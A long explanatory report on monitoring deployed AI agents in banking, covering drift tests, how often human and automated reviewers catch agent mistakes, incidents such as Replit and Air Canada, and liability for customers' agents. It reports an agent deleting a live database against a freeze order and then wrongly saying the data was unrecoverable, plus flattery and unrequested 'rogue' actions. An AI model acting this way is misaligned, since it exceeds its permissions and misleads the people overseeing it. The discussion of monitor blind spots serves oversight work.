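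It helps to compare the results case by case. Suppose the agent sorts 450 of the 500 complaints correctly at launch and 430 a month later. From the totals alone, a change this large would occur by chance about one time in 20, which is weak evidence when the test is run every week. But suppose 30 complaints went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. If the agent's underlying accuracy had not changed, the 40 switches should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to ten would occur only about once in 450 tests. The case-by-case comparison is more sensitive because it ignores the 460 complaints on which the result stayed the same.

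Providers can do this on a much larger scale. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the new model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This result is reassuring about the new version, but it comes from OpenAI's own programming tasks, so a bank still has to test how the model sorts customer complaints.

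Unlike the other methods here, fixed tests have a record on real changes in live services, with mixed results. They missed the flattery in GPT-4o because they didn't include the right questions. They also missed the lost reasoning in Claude Code. That bug appeared only after an hour's pause, so a test that always starts a fresh session cannot trigger it. A broader set of tests did detect the damage from the instruction to write shorter answers. OpenAI and Anthropic give no false-alarm rates for their tests.

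The test also has to run on the same servers as real work. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about four cases in a 500-case test would go to the wrong servers, too few to notice. In the worst hour, about 80 would have. For this reason, Anthropic now plans to run its quality tests continuously on its live systems.

### Comparing sequences of actions

A fixed test covers only the cases in it. To monitor real work, a bank can compare what the agent does now with what it did before. The bank first reduces each log to a list of actions, such as "look up transaction", "read policy" and "pay refund". It then counts how often one action follows another during a period when people have checked the agent's work. It repeats the count each week and raises an alarm if the pattern has changed by more than its normal variation.

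The order of an agent's actions matters as well as the mix. Suppose the payment-disputes agent looked up the transaction before paying in 95% of refunds at launch, but in only 170 of this week's 200. The expected number is 190, with a standard deviation of about three, so the fall is far too large to be due to chance. If the agent looked up the other 30 transactions after paying, the total numbers of look-ups and refunds would be unchanged, and the problem would not show up in a simple count.

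MI9, the Barclays framework described earlier, makes this kind of comparison separately for each goal, but its test used artificial scenarios. MI9 also requires detailed records of everything the agent does, which Voroshilov considers unrealistic for a small firm whose compliance consultant works two days a month.

His experiment suggests a cheaper version, in which the firm raises an alarm whenever the agent's search leaves out any of the three required conditions. With the conditions listed in its instructions, the agent left out at least one in all 15 runs under pressure but went on to email ineligible people in only four, so the alarm would often come before any harm. It would apparently have raised no false alarms in the ten runs without pressure, but so few runs are also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

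### The covariance test for a trading policy

A fund may rent a trading system but be unable to see how it makes decisions. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) propose monitoring how strongly such a system's trades respond to costs. Their statistic is based on covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together.

In their simulated example, the system chooses a trade size once per period for 500 periods. The size depends on the cost of trading and on other information:

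trade size = other information − θ × cost.

A fixed limit keeps the size between −1.5 and 1.5. θ measures how strongly the system reacts to cost. It is 0.2 when the fund approves the system and jumps to 1.2 at period 300 without the fund's knowledge. The system never exceeds its limit and its profits may not fall, so ordinary controls could easily miss the change.

The simpler version of the test needs only the observed costs and trades:

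1. Take the last 20 periods and work out the average cost and average trade size.
2. For each period, multiply the cost's distance from its average by the trade's distance from its average.
3. Average the 20 products, reverse the sign and halve the result.
4. Raise an alarm if this number exceeds its mean during an approved period by four standard deviations.

With θ at 0.2, a cost one unit above average reduces the trade by 0.2. The simulated costs have a variance of 1, so the statistic should be about 0.1. With θ at 1.2, the statistic would be 0.6, but the limit on trade size caps the largest reactions and reduces it to about 0.45.

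The halved covariance estimates what Aldridge and Krawciw call regret, the loss from acting on the expected cost instead of the actual one. They show that, for a system that minimises costs, the exact loss in a period is

loss = −∫₀¹ Δ × [trade(expected cost + uΔ) − trade(expected cost)] du,

where Δ is the actual cost minus the expected cost, and u runs from 0 (no surprise) to 1 (the full surprise). For the rule above, ignoring the limit, the bracket equals −θuΔ, and the integral comes to θΔ²/2. This is where the halving comes from. The "other information" appears in both terms in the bracket and cancels out.

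That cancellation makes a second version of the test much faster. If the provider lets the fund rerun old decisions with different costs and everything else unchanged, the fund can calculate the loss directly, using 16 values of u for each period. The results for the simulated system were:

| | Observed trades only | With reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 0.128 | 0.107 |
| Alarm level | 0.445 | 0.251 |
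| Average after the change | 0.413 | 0.502 |
| Delay in the main example | 55 periods | 7 periods |
| Average delay in 30 simulations | 16.3 periods | 5.5 periods |

The delay lasted 55 periods because the average was below the alarm level even after the change, so the fund had to wait for an unusually high reading. The 30 simulations show that this example was unlucky. In the main example, neither version raised a false alarm during the 100 periods set aside to check for them. Across the simulations, the version with reruns gave false alarms in about 1% of periods. Aldridge and Krawciw do not report that rate for the simpler version.

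They also adapted the method to a fraud model that began declining too many legitimate customers from one group. The share of customers it wrongly declined rose from 11% to 25% in that group and fell from 11% to 5% among everyone else. The overall share of declined payments stayed at 12.5%, and fraud losses barely moved, so neither figure triggered an alarm in 200 batches of payments.

The method divides the regret by the covariance, a ratio that falls when a model's mistakes become confident and systematic instead of borderline. It detected the change after 13 batches. In repeated simulations the average delay was 18 batches and the false alarm rate was 0.4%, but the method missed a weaker change in 17% of cases. It also can't work until the bank knows which payments were fraudulent, which can take weeks.

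Both examples are artificial, and each involves a single sudden change, so nobody yet knows how well the method handles a gradual change or a real trading system. The alarm as described detects only a stronger reaction to costs, so the fund also needs a lower limit to catch a system that reacts too little.

Applying it to a language-model agent would be harder still. The mathematics assumes that the system minimises a cost according to a fixed rule, but an agent that sorts complaints or writes to customers has no obvious cost to put in the formula. The faster version would need 341 reruns for each 20-period check. If the model gives different answers to identical requests, as GPT-OSS-120B did, the reruns would bring back some of the noise they are meant to remove.

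### What a deployer can do without access to the model

Besides recording the agent's instructions and the model version, a deployer needs a timestamped log of every request, answer and action. The model's name could have stayed the same throughout Anthropic's faults, which were in its servers in 2025 and in the software and instructions around the model in 2026.

Customers can analyse such records in depth. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files and more than 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved* (2026), a news article on the case. Her audit was among the analyses that drew attention to the decline before Anthropic explained it. Few banks will do an audit this detailed, but most could keep a weekly count of what their agents do.

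Running the same test cases by two routes can also help. In August 2025 misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to Anthropic but only 0.18% on Amazon's service. A bank that sent its test set to both at the end of that month could have seen different results from the same model and attributed the difference to the servers. Hospitals made a similar comparison when they ran the old and new sepsis models side by side. If results get worse on both routes, the bank should check its own instructions and documents before complaining to either provider.

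The contract can require notice of changes, including those the provider considers minor. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that it also require the provider to confirm the model version and give the customer the right to rerun old decisions, though they note that providers do not yet routinely grant that right. A small customer may not get these terms. Notice also can't help with bugs like Anthropic's, because a provider can't announce a change it doesn't know it has made.

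Some faults will therefore be too rare for a deployer to detect, and it has to guard against those by limiting what the agent can do. The restricted search tool in Voroshilov's experiment worked whether or not anyone noticed that the agent had drifted. A cap on total refunds would limit the payment-disputes agent in the same way, including on a weekend when its model had become too agreeable.

The deployer also needs another way to handle the work when the agent fails a test. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day, but its customers could not. A bank can keep a second model ready, provided it has run the test set on that model too, or it can pass the cases to staff. If it has laid off the staff who used to handle disputes, it may leave a faulty agent running because nobody else can do the work.

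## Human reviewers: how often they intervene and what they catch

A bank that keeps its disputes staff can also ask them to check the agent's work. How much this helps depends on how often they check and on p, the chance that a check finds the mistake. Recent studies give rough figures for both, and in two of them, people supervising agents let through roughly 40% to 60% of the mistakes.

### How people supervise Claude Code

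Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's API, which thousands of businesses use to build their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could examine only single actions on the API, where it sampled about a million of them.

Claude Code usually works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

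By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Experienced users do this more often, and they also interrupt more often:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Stretches of work the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

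This looks like a move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary (being "on the loop"). Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once the agent acts without asking for approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but some of them probably replace refusals that the same users would once have made at a prompt.

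Anthropic also attributes the rise in automatic approval to growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, suggests that people who keep approving may instead be tired or short of time. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. Some of these users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The experienced users in Anthropic's study are also an unusual group. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day.

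Anthropic counted interruptions, not mistakes, so its data can't show whether users stopped the right actions. Suppose experienced users interrupt 90 of 1,000 stretches of work, and 20 of the 1,000 contain a serious mistake. The 90 interrupted stretches might include all 20 with mistakes or none. Across all users, about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A low count is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have had less to correct.

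On the API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

These findings may not apply to banks, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions on the API and finance for no more than a few per cent. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but a loan officer can't test a lending decision that way. Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, though it sells agents and so has a commercial interest in that advice.

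### Professionals who knew the system might discriminate

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight protects against discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

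The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well or repaid generously. They worked under one of three conditions:

- 460 decided alone.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

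The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. That group still followed its system as closely as the group using the fair system did.

Professionals deciding alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality, because participants still partly followed their own preferences.

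When the system clearly graded one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's output. But the system's weak influence was still enough to change the overall pattern of choices. If a system tips one choice in twenty towards a man, it will change 50 decisions in a thousand, though nobody will notice it in a single file.

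Thirteen volunteers said in interviews that they saw their job as representing their employer. They put the company's interests above their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the system and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Findings from 13 volunteers can't be generalised to the whole profession, but a bank could provide both the advice and the feedback fairly cheaply.

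### What reviewers miss

Other experiments did find automation bias, though its size varied a lot. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. After seeing the advice, they corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of assessments). Time pressure did not make changes to a wrong judgement more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

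The way a firm sets up the review can make the bias worse. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that they believed an AI system had taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected accepted more wrong ones. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. An approval screen that needs one click to accept and a written explanation to refuse probably also leads reviewers to accept more errors.

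The most informative experiment on agents is the one mentioned earlier from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In it, 36 programmers used a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some of the faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

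Reviewers who caught a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. A firm that measures its reviewers by clicks or cases per hour could therefore reward the worst ones. Self-rated beginners caught 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

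In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

| | Approve every action | A model decides which actions to ask about | Users set rules in advance |
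|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, but the group that set its own rules did clearly worse than the group that approved everything. The people who set their own rules mostly chose "ask me", and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

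Some of these approvals were not really mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding the phone call, the first group still approved 32% of the unrequested actions. The exercise took only two or three minutes of each person's attention, so it can't show approval fatigue, the habit of approving without looking after too many prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. People who see such prompts all day in real jobs may well do worse than Yan's participants.

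### Twenty-four reviewers, or half of one

Suppose the payment-disputes agent takes 5,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking every action would take 167 hours a day. If each reviewer works seven productive hours, the bank needs 24 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Each would check about 210 actions a day. If they caught 39% of serious mistakes, as Dissanayake's programmers did, about three in five would still get through. Allowing four minutes per action might help, but the bank would then need 48 reviewers.

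A 2% sample is 100 actions a day, which one person can check in three hours and twenty minutes. This is enough to track common errors. By the earlier calculation, the reviewer would take about eight days to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%.

Rare errors are another matter, because any single bad action has a 98% chance of never reaching the reviewer. If a new fault starts producing bad actions, the number it produces before a reviewer is likely to have caught even one is:

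| Chance that review has caught at least one | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 bad actions | 88 bad actions |
| 95% | 149 bad actions | 379 bad actions |

At ten bad actions a day, the last figure means 38 days. A bank might accept this for wrong refunds of $40, but not if each bad action sends a customer's medical details to a stranger. In that case, it needs a control that blocks the action.

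Only part of the sample has to be random. If the agent pays 60 refunds a day above $500, a reviewer who checks 100 cases a day can check all 60 and pick the other 40 at random. Without the random cases, the bank would learn nothing about small refunds.

### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. The EU's data protection law, for instance, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition if "meaningful human review" follows.

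According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Green also argues that the policies still make faulty systems acceptable, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person in charge of the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

Once an agent is running, a reviewer who catches 39% of its mistakes is better than none, but Green's point is about the decision to run it. Suppose an agent makes 50 serious mistakes a day, and a bank would launch it only if no more than ten reached customers. The managers assume that reviewers will catch 90%, which leaves five, so they launch it. The reviewers catch only 39%, and about 30 mistakes a day reach customers. The bank would not have launched the agent without reviewers, so the managers' misplaced confidence in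 them caused the harm.

Green recommends that agencies justify in writing why they want an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public review and approve the case before the algorithm is used. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act for the German research institute ZEW, also recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails.

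Public approval makes less sense for a private bank's refund agent than for a court's sentencing software, but the demand for evidence applies to both. A bank that relies on its reviewers should measure what they catch and use that figure to decide whether to launch. Green's argument is weakest where oversight has been shown to work, so the practical dispute is about whether firms can improve review enough to show that it does.

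### Asking less often and showing more

Under selective escalation, software passes only the riskier actions to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and finds that passing on more actions can make a system less safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes five serious mistakes a day. A strict filter sends a reviewer 100 actions, including three of the mistakes, and the reviewer catches 80% of those, or 2.4. A looser filter sends 500 actions, including four of the mistakes, but the reviewer is tired and catches only 40%, or 1.6. The paper's own results come from modelling, not from observing reviewers as they tire.

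The simplest filter is a payment threshold. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has recommended human approval of agents' payments above a set amount, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. But reviewers may still approve the actions a filter flags. Yan's model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people approved 46% of them anyway.

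Better displays ought to help too. Citigroup's trader dismissed warnings that were mostly off the screen, and users of coding agents complain that prompts show a command but not what it will do to their files. However, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, and people still let many of the actions through.

A test at Microsoft is also discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They compared it with an ordinary log of steps, using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

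| Effect of the new display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the user missed an error | 0.85 |

People found errors faster, but they were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they were wrong. All three results are very uncertain because there were only 12 participants. If the increase in confidence is real, it is a serious drawback, since a confident reviewer has little reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

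### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Planted errors let a firm estimate p, as described earlier, and they may also raise it. In Dissanayake's experiment, some faults were obvious because they failed the automatic checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Seeing an obvious fault seems to make people more careful, but perhaps only for a few minutes.

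The second figure comes from just six people, and across the whole experiment it made no difference whether the silent fault came before or after an obvious one. Feedback on real results looks more promising. Participants caught 28% of the silent faults in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier work turned out, though some of that improvement may be due to practice. Their confidence barely changed, so a firm can't ask reviewers how sure they are instead of planting errors.

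If alertness fades this fast, a bank has to plant errors often. Ten planted errors among the 100 sampled actions would take 20 minutes of review time a day. The bank must also make sure that planted refunds never pay out.

### Automated reviewers

A second AI model can check all 5,000 actions without getting tired. The Asian Banker reports that some securities regulators are experimenting with the idea. In Yan's study, the model that selected actions for the user to review caught all seven unrequested actions and sent the user only three of the 11 legitimate ones.

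That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a model would recognise its own mistakes, because Yan wrote the seven actions for the experiment. In a separate test, Yan had a model sort software tools by what they could do, so that a program could block the forbidden kinds. The program failed to block 14% of the forbidden tools. Referring cases to a person when the model was unsure reduced this only to 11%, because the model was usually confident when it was wrong. When Yan repeated the question for ten difficult tools, the model gave inconsistent answers about what five of them did.

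None of these studies measured how often the reviewing model shares the agent's mistakes, which is what a bank most needs to know. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is close to a real example of a shared mistake, because OpenAI tested the model partly with the same kind of user rating used to train it. Anthropic's autonomy study is a milder example, because Claude tended to overestimate how much humans were supervising it when it judged records of its own use.

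An automated reviewer can miss far more mistakes than its test results suggest if it makes the same errors as the agent. Suppose a bank's agent makes 50 serious mistakes a day, and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors that staff plant to test it. The bank expects the reviewer to miss five mistakes a day. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from misreading an ambiguous refund policy, and the reviewer misreads it in the same way, it will miss all 25 of those and two or three of the others, or about 28 a day. Adding a second copy of the same reviewer won't help catch the 25.

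Using a model from another provider may reduce the overlap, though two models can still misread the same badly written policy. To check, the bank can give the reviewer real mistakes by the agent, without labelling them, and compare its score with its score on planted errors. A much lower score on the real mistakes suggests shared blind spots. This test covers only mistakes somebody has already found, so a person should also check a random sample of the actions the automated reviewer has approved. That is a better use of the half-day than repeating checks the software can do.

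## Incidents with deployed AI agents and who was held responsible

Banks rarely publish the mistakes their reviewers find. Most of what outsiders know about agents' mistakes comes from customers who complained, went to a tribunal or posted screenshots. Few public cases include enough detail to tell who checked the system and when. The four below do, though only two involve AI agents.

| | Replit | Air Canada | Earnest | Customer onboarding |
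|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2022, decided 2024 | Settled 2025 | Published 2026 |
| System | AI agent | Chatbot that only answered questions | Lending model (a model case, not an agent case) | AI agents |
| Permission | Change a live database | Answer customers | Score loan applicants and reject some automatically | Check identities and decide routine cases |
| Last human check | User ordered a freeze, but nobody approved the command | None on record | Allegedly no test for unfair results | Staff had approved the old policy but not yet the new one |
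| Detection delay | Apparently less than a day | At least 89 days | Not public | Not public |
| Harm | Lost records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, later restored | Customer overpaid by C$650.88 | Allegedly worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants | Needless identity checks |
| Who bore it | User lost time, and Replit offered a refund | Airline | Applicants, and the lender paid $2.5 million | Applicants |

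### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app that held business contacts. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but that instruction existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still run commands on the live database, and it ran one that deleted the database's contents.

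The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. It also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news stories repeated this. A language model's explanation of its own action is just more generated text, so that explanation is poor evidence of what happened, and the log of commands is much better evidence.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Separating them is a better remedy than a firmer instruction, because an agent can't delete a live database it can't access. No court or regulator examined the case, so the public account comes mostly from posts by Lemkin and Masad.

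### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that correctly ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

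That was 89 days after the conversation. The error may have gone undetected for longer, because the chatbot could have given other customers the same answer before Moffatt asked.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held Air Canada responsible for inaccurate information its website chatbot gave a customer (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had lost money by relying on it. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

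The decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts, and the sum awarded was small. Still, a firm that is responsible for its chatbot's statements will find it hard to deny responsibility for its agent's actions. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and might well have lost without it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

### Earnest's lending model

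Earnest, a student-loan company, used a statistical model to help decide who got a loan and on what terms. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged that it had not tested the model for discriminatory results.

One of the model's inputs was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white ones. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. The attorney general also objected that Earnest gave rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for its decisions.

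This could happen without any drift in the system's behaviour. As with Epic's sepsis model, comparing the system with its own past results would not have revealed the problem. Detecting it meant comparing groups of applicants, which the settlement now requires Earnest to do regularly. Because the company settled, no court tested the allegations.

### An onboarding agent and an outdated policy

No financial regulator in the US or UK appears to have published a finding in 2026 about harm caused by a firm's own AI agent. The most useful account from inside the industry is *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), which describes agents that checked the identity of new customers for a US consumer-credit product. Previously, staff and simple rules handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. The agents settled about four in five cases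 on the same day and sent the rest to people.

The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. The new policy reached the system, but a member of staff had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept applying the old policy and put these applicants through the extra check.

Internal auditors found the problem after the system's monitoring missed it. Monitoring for drift would probably have missed it too, because the reference had changed while the agents behaved exactly as before.

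The human approval step was partly to blame because, although it protected the agents from a wrong policy, it also kept them on an old one. Guda and colleagues suggest treating an unapproved new version as a warning and sending the affected cases to a person until someone approves it. They are not quite consistent, since they blame the approval step for the failure but elsewhere describe it as part of the remedy. They also don't report how many customers were affected or how long the delay lasted, and the underlying records are confidential.

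### Customers bring their own agents

In autumn 2026 banks faced a different problem. Customers were giving their usernames and passwords to AI assistants that the banks had neither built nor bought, and the assistants then logged in as the customer. In *Scoop*, Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) cites unnamed sources who described agents inside accounts at major US banks. Some agents appeared to take steps the customer had not asked for, and some contacted call centres.

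One executive said that the bank struggled to distinguish an agent the customer had authorised from one that had "gone rogue". The bank sees a correct password in both cases. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two speakers at an industry conference had warned in June that banks' fraud and identity checks were not designed for software acting as the customer.

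By then the banks had already begun to act. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes the restrictions:

- **JPMorgan** would block outside agents until it had built its own protective tools. It mentioned a risk of thousands of "rogue agents".
- **Bank of America** limited agents' access while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.
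- **Citi** did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers could still share read-only data through certain approved services.

Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, though its spokesperson denied that the bank had seen any rogue agents on its platforms. None of these banks has published how many agents it detected or how much money customers lost, so there is little evidence of actual harm, though the risk is plausible.

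The banks also have a commercial motive, because an agent could move idle cash from a current account into one that pays interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu reports an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on this money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that several banks are also building their own assistants.

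Read-only access is nevertheless a sensible limit for now. It stops an agent from moving money but still lets a customer use one to plan a budget. A permanent ban on outside agents would be harder to justify on security grounds, especially if a bank's own assistant could make the same payments.

### When the customer's agent pays the wrong person

Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay a plumber $200, and it sends $2,000 to a different plumber. Can she get the money back from her bank?

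For consumer accounts in the US, who bears the loss from a transfer depends mainly on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The bank then bears most or all of the loss if the customer reports it in time.

But if the customer has given someone her card or password and that person goes beyond what she allowed, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person no longer has her permission. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker.

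An AI agent is software, which is not a "person" under Regulation E, but that probably doesn't help the customer. The bank can avoid liability by arguing either that the agent is merely her tool, so she made the payment herself, or that she gave her password to the company that runs the agent, so the exception for shared passwords applies. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, similarly describes password sharing as transferring liability to the customer under Regulation E.

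| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The customer's agent misreads her request and pays the wrong person | Customer |
| The agent pays more than she allowed | Customer |
| The agent pays again after she has told the bank it no longer has permission | Bank |
| A thief steals her password from the agent's provider and empties the account | Mostly the bank, if she reports it promptly |
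| The bank's own agent changes the amount she entered | Bank, which must correct the error |

These are interpretations of rules written for people, and courts may disagree. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

The customer can still ask the wrong plumber to return the money, or claim against the company that runs the agent. She may recover little from the company, because software contracts often limit what the provider has to pay, and the company best able to fix the agent could pay nothing.

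UK law offers a partial alternative. A customer can authorise a regulated company to start payments for her without giving it her password. If one of those payments was unauthorised, her bank must normally refund her first and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault, which gives the company a reason to be careful. This rule would not settle the case of the plumber, though, because the bank and the company might both argue that she had consented to the payment.

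### What the banks' contract terms can change

Wells Fargo added a section on AI agents to its online agreement, effective 24 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, the section treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". It makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents. The terms cover both personal and business accounts.

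Citi went further that month. According to a Korean news article, 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, the bank treats everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. The article also lists PNC and Citizens among the banks that have changed their terms.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so the new terms matter less than they seem to in the two clearest situations. The customer probably already bears the loss by law when an agent makes a mistake, and a payment made after a thief takes over the agent is probably unauthorised even if the contract defines it as authorised.

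The terms may matter more for business accounts, which the Act does not cover, and for harm that does not involve a payment, such as an agent closing a savings account. They may also discourage valid claims, because a customer who reads that her agent acts "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may not realise that the law still protects her against a thief.

One reasonable argument for making customers pay for their agents' mistakes is that they chose the agent and gave it instructions the bank never saw. Banks would also probably block agents altogether if they had to cover every misunderstanding. But few customers can judge whether an agent is reliable, and hardly anyone will watch one all day. The bank can cap the size of an agent's payments or hold unusual ones until the customer confirms them, but it would have less reason to do so if the customer bore the whole loss.

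The argument is much weaker for hacked agents, because customers have no practical way to check an AI company's security. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026), a report in the payments trade publication PYMNTS.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

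These disputes are easier to settle if someone can show what the agent did and why. The onboarding system's agents logged the tools they used but did not record which applicant each entry belonged to, so auditors who started from a rejected application could not reliably find the documents and checks behind it.

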